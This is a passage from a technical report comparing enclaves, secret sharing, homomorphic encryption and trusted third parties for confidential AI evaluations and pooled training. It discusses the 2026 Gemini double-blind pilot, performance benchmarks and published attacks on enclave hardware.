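An enclave is designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two versions for data centres, protect a whole virtual machine. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it creates when the virtual machine starts and destroys when it stops. Recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) extend the protection to the model running on them. Inside the chips, the program works on unencrypted data, so it needs no shares or triples and runs at nearly full speed. However, a single flaw can expose all the data.

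Before sending anything, the data owners need evidence that they are dealing with a real enclave running the agreed program. Trask and colleagues explain how attestation provides it:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the hashes.
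3. Each data owner checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. If everything matches, the owner sends its data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

A matching hash helps only if the owners know what the software does. The best evidence is public source code that anyone can compile into exactly the same file. The processor's firmware is closed, so the owners have to trust Intel or AMD for that layer.

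In a confidential evaluation, the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, but the evaluator wants to be sure that the code doesn't copy the questions. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets the developer black out parts of the code, provided those parts call only functions on an approved list. Such a list would include adding two matrices but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can black out parts of its scoring code in the same way, and nothing runs until both sides approve. Whoever rents the machine can also switch it off, but has no other extra power.

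### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Evaluator | UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Machine | Nvidia H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, on Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 with Intel TDX, on Google's cloud |
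| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

The 2024 trial, with Anthropic as the developer, is the 28-minute pilot described earlier. The model and the questions were public, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, so the trial tested the procedure for agreeing on a computation, not whether companies would trust the enclave with real secrets. Trask and colleagues report that participants wanted a simpler sign of security, like the padlock in a web browser.

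On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) acknowledges that evaluators had until then relied on contracts and on promises not to log their prompts. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

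The technical report gives no scores or running times, and its overhead figure of under 5% comes from Nvidia. It gives more detail on what the evaluators had to accept. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect or restrict all of Google's code for Gemini, which used proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

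So the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google while using Google's machines and some Google code they had not seen, and while relying on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine. This is still safer than sending prompts through the ordinary interface, where a logging mistake could put the questions into a training set. To get the questions from the enclave, Google would have had to subvert a security product that it sells to other customers. But the pilot protects much better against accidents than against a developer determined to cheat. An independent cloud firm and an independent attestation service would strengthen the protection against cheating.

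### How much an enclave slows the work

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same jobs with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. It does not measure security. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. The table shows the time for one training step.

| Model | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
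|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers (bf16) | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The arithmetic ran as fast as before, and all the extra time went on encrypting the traffic between GPUs. Developers use 8-bit numbers to speed up training, but here 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit even without protection, so the 24% may not be typical of a well-tuned 8-bit run.

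With well-configured software, a finished model ran only 1% to 3% slower in protected mode. With standard software on a single GPU, it ran 34% to 39% slower, because protected mode made the GPU wait while each new token was copied out. Moving the copying to a separate worker, with related changes, brought the loss below 1%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its measurements on a model with 397 billion weights show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the inputs and the number of simultaneous requests.

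Even the worst of these figures is far smaller than the overhead of secret sharing. Asad and Grunseid's protected machine ran a model with 229 billion weights and produced a total of about 2,500 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests. At that rate, one of those requests could complete the 10,000-token agent task in about two minutes, while PUMA would take 19 days on shares.

These results cover only one machine. In protected mode, data moving between GPUs in different machines must pass through the main processors instead of taking the usual direct path between GPU memory and the network. This route uses an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a larger cluster.

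### Attacks on enclaves

In secret sharing, a single share provably reveals nothing about the data. Enclaves have no such proof, so data owners have to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, whoever verifies the attestation, and all the software inside the enclave.

The security of enclaves also depends on trusting everyone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older kind of server memory, and TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to the current kind, DDR5.

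The attacks work because server chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same text every time, until the key changes. If an enclave repeatedly stores "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who learns what an encrypted "yes" looks like can recognise every later one without knowing the key. Reusing the random number 917 for two secrets is the same mistake. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers avoided this weakness, but could protect far less memory.

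TEE.fail recovered the key that an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestation reports, even though the machine's status was fully up to date. Someone with that key can sign a report for an unprotected computer. The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI workloads without protection. A data owner could therefore do every check correctly and still send its records to an attacker.

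Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel pointed to an encryption feature in some of its processors that can add protection and urged customers to secure their machines physically. The Battering RAM researchers said that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes the same about the whole class of attacks and calls waiting for new hardware unrealistic.

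Other attacks need no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors using software alone. An attacker who has this secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, so updates don't restore trust in those chips. The attacker must control the host machine and its firmware, as a cloud operator does. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued a security notice in May 2026. Data owners can protect themselves by refusing those chips.

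Side channels reveal data through a program's behaviour instead of its memory contents. A tokeniser looks up pieces of text in a table, and the host can observe which parts of memory it accesses. *OTRO* (2026) reports that an attack called TDXRay used this to reconstruct prompts from an Intel TDX virtual machine with more than 90% similarity. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD classes the techniques as known behaviour outside the threat model of its own enclaves and leaves the defence to software developers. The attack matters here because the prompts in a secret test need protection and the Gemini pilot used TDX. The evaluator could close this channel by converting its questions into token numbers on its own computer, as it would for MPC, if the developer disclosed the tokeniser.

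### Checking where the machine is

Since the physical flaw will remain for some time, recent defences try to establish who has the machine. In Sakurai's design, a cloud firm or other organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it manages. The data owner checks that the identifier in the attestation report has a certificate. A key stolen from an attacker's own machine no longer helps, because the manufacturer has tied that key to a different identifier. The check takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar ownership certificate for its chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

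This keeps out strangers, but not the organisation that runs the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to that organisation's own hardware from the threat model. In the Gemini pilot, a certificate that the machine belonged to Google would have reassured Google about its weights but would not have protected the evaluators' questions. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave as secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. After TEE.fail, a cloud provider willing to tamper with its own machines may be able to break the enclave without the chip maker's help.

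### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption keeps the data encrypted throughout, so it needs neither special hardware nor two parties that promise not to collude. It suits confidential tests particularly well. The evaluator encrypts its questions, the developer runs its model on them without handing over the weights, and only the evaluator can decrypt the answers.

Homomorphic encryption is slow, although it is getting faster. At *TurboFHE*'s 21.6 seconds per prompt for Llama-3-8B, the 5,153 passages in the TRUCE test would take about 31 hours if they were similar in length to the prompts. The MPC run would take nearly six days, including key delivery, so homomorphic encryption may now be the better of the two for a model of this size. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the right model, unless the developer added a proof that it had done so.

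Training takes longer because every update adds to a chain of encrypted calculations. *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) kept a public model fixed and trained only a final layer on encrypted data, which took between 9 and 57 minutes on five standard datasets. The photograph classifier trained on shares in 3.4 hours was the same kind of job, but on different data and hardware. If one developer held the decryption key, it could read everyone's records, so the pool's members would have to split the key among themselves, as the companies in SCRAM did.

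Homomorphic encryption also depends on lattice problems remaining hard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the usual homomorphic schemes are built on structured lattices too. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two US lattice standards but will probably improve. This finding does not show that homomorphic encryption is safe, because homomorphic encryption usually allows much less noise relative to the size of its numbers than those standards do, which makes the underlying problem easier. The attack requires a large quantum computer, but a rival could store encrypted records until one exists.

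This hardly matters for a test whose questions expire in two years, but it might for medical records or weapons knowledge. A single additive share never becomes readable, but the security of the encrypted connections that carry the shares, and of any triples made with homomorphic encryption, also depends on problems that future computers might solve.

### Running shares inside enclaves

Two computing parties can each run their half of an MPC protocol inside an enclave, preferably with enclaves of different makes in different buildings. An attacker then has to break into both, and a disloyal employee cannot simply copy a file of shares. Attestation also gives each party evidence that the other is running the agreed program, which makes a semi-honest protocol easier to accept. The job still has all the overhead of secret sharing, so adding enclaves is worthwhile only if the developers have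 already decided they can tolerate that overhead.

Enclaves can also replace the dealer. Each of the two computing parties has an enclave, and the enclaves agree on a secret seed. Both enclaves generate the same triples or keys from the seed, and each outputs only its own party's share. Nobody has to deliver the 1,300 terabytes of keys in the TRUCE example, and the records never enter either enclave.

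This arrangement is weak because each party has one of these enclaves in its own building. A party that broke into its enclave would learn the other side's random numbers and could use them to unmask the data in the messages it received. If the developer and the evaluator were the computing parties, those with the strongest motive to break in would have physical access to the enclaves. It would be better for two outside organisations to do the computing, or for a dealer's enclave to sit on a third organisation's premises, though the keys would then have to be sent from there to the computing parties.

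### Giving the data to someone trustworthy

The oldest arrangement is to hand the records to an outside laboratory under contract. This adds no computing overhead and works with any model or test. The laboratory's staff can read the data, so they can judge suspicious labels directly.

The laboratory's staff could also leak the records, hackers could steal them and a court could demand them. The laboratory may fear lawsuits, as outside organisations did in Boston. Users may never have agreed to let another organisation read their conversations, and a promise to delete the data is hard to verify. The laboratory can reduce the risk of staff leaks by doing the main computation in an enclave and letting a few named people read only small samples.

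For tests, developers and evaluators can also do without the third party and keep relying on contracts and zero-logging. This is reasonable if the evaluator can accept the risk of its questions leaking. An evaluator that writes new questions for every test might prefer it to weeks of legal and code review, which Trask and colleagues now consider the main bottleneck for enclave tests.

| Arrangement | Whom the owners must trust | What stays hidden | Overhead | Largest demonstrated job |
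|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Enough computing parties not to collude, and any dealer | Data and weights, from each computing party | About 230 times in the 7-billion-weight TRUCE test, before keys | Running 13 billion weights; fine-tuning 355 million |
| Enclave | Chip makers, the attestation verifier, and anyone with physical access | Data, weights and possibly architecture, from the operator | 1–3% for running a model and 10–13% for training, if well configured | Running 397 billion weights; training steps on about 43 billion, on one machine |
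| Homomorphic encryption | Whoever holds the key | Data, from the machine that computes | 21.6 seconds per prompt for 8 billion weights on eight GPUs | Running 8 billion weights; training a final layer |
| Trusted third party | Its staff and its security | Data, from the other owners only | None | Any job an ordinary data centre can do |

Enclaves and third parties look fastest in the table, and most jobs will not justify a slower arrangement. Secret sharing is worth its overhead when the job is small and a leak would be permanent.

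### Incident totals

For monthly incident counts, the developers should use additive sharing between two independent operators. This takes very little computation, so an enclave would add dependence on chip makers without saving meaningful computing time.

The companies could use private set intersection to count the banned accounts that appear at more than one of them, provided the account details match exactly. If offenders use slightly different details at each company, an enclave would handle the fuzzy matching much more easily. If the companies suspect one another of understating their figures, they need an auditor who can read the incident logs.

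### A misuse detector trained on pooled records

The three developers should start with the trial run suggested earlier, training a final layer on secret-shared data. If pooling helps, they should use secure aggregation to train an adapter on a public model, since all three will receive the finished detector anyway. They can still use secret sharing to cross-check one another's labels.

An enclave could train the same adapter in minutes. But this would put 60,000 private conversations on one machine, and its operator might be able to extract them. User conversations stay sensitive for years, so a flaw discovered later could still do harm if the operator had kept a copy of the encrypted traffic.

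Secure aggregation becomes less attractive if one developer's data are so unusual that the other two could recognise them in the summed updates. The developers could then train the adapter on shares instead, which is estimated to take a week and cost $9,300. If their conversations are 500 tokens or longer, they would need either exact truncation or an enclave. An enclave also makes it practical to search for good training settings.

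### A confidential test of a frontier model

Here the evaluator should use an enclave, but on better terms than in the Gemini pilot. A cloud firm with no stake in the developer should own the machine, and the evaluator should verify the attestation itself or choose someone independent to do it. Both sides should accept only listed processors in a known building. The evaluator should also tokenise its questions before sending them.

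Moving the test to a neutral cloud shifts some risk to the developer. Gemini's weights were as safe as usual when the test ran on Google's own machines, but a cloud provider's engineers could in principle attack the enclave and steal them. A developer may refuse to take this risk with its best model. The two sides could instead keep the machine in a locked room during the test, with seals and cameras, and allow neither side to enter alone.

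Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. Eight B200 GPUs have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. That is enough for a model as large as DeepSeek's, with 1.6 trillion weights, at 4 bits per weight (800 gigabytes) but not at 8 bits (1,600 gigabytes). If the developer normally serves the model at higher precision, reducing it to 4 bits for the test could change its answers, so the evaluator would need several machines.

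The recommendation would change for a smaller model and a short multiple-choice test. Homomorphic encryption or MPC is slow but possible for models with up to about 10 billion weights, and an evaluator with questions about weapons may accept a wait of a few days to avoid depending on enclave hardware. If the questions are too dangerous even for these methods, a government institute could insist on testing the model in its own secure facility, and the developer would have to trust the institute with the weights.

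### Pretraining on pooled text

Pools should not try to pretrain on shares, but enclaves are a more serious possibility, at least for small models. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8.6 billion weights and ten trillion tokens needs about 5 × 10²³ operations. Asad and Grunseid measured 550 trillion operations per second under enclave protection, apparently for each GPU. At that rate, one machine with eight GPUs would finish in just under four years, whereas training only an adapter on shares with two servers would take 35,000 years.

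Five such machines could finish in about nine months if they exchanged data quickly enough. Each step of 8.4 million tokens would take about 20 seconds of computing, after which the machines would have to combine about 17 gigabytes of gradients. They could probably do that in a few seconds, even over the slow encrypted path. DeepSeek's larger model would need nearly 100 machines to finish in the same time. Its experts would be spread across those machines and exchange data throughout every step, which nobody has shown to work in protected mode.

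For a frontier model, the owners would therefore do better to negotiate a contract with one developer or a neutral laboratory. Licensed text is less secret than user conversations, and a publisher mainly wants payment and a limit on copying, which a contract can provide. Owners that refuse to hand over their text could each train an expert on their own text and merge the experts, as in *FlexOlmo*, if they accept that others may extract some of the text from the experts.

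New hardware could change this advice within a few years. A standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards connect directly to an enclave with encryption all the way, which would remove the detour between machines. Asad and Grunseid note that the hardware and drivers for it are not yet available on the system they tested. If later measurements on many machines show a slowdown close to today's 10% to 13%, a pool of publishers or hospitals could reasonably accept it to keep its text from the company running the data centre. By then, the chips would also need to resist someone with a $1,000 device and access to the building.
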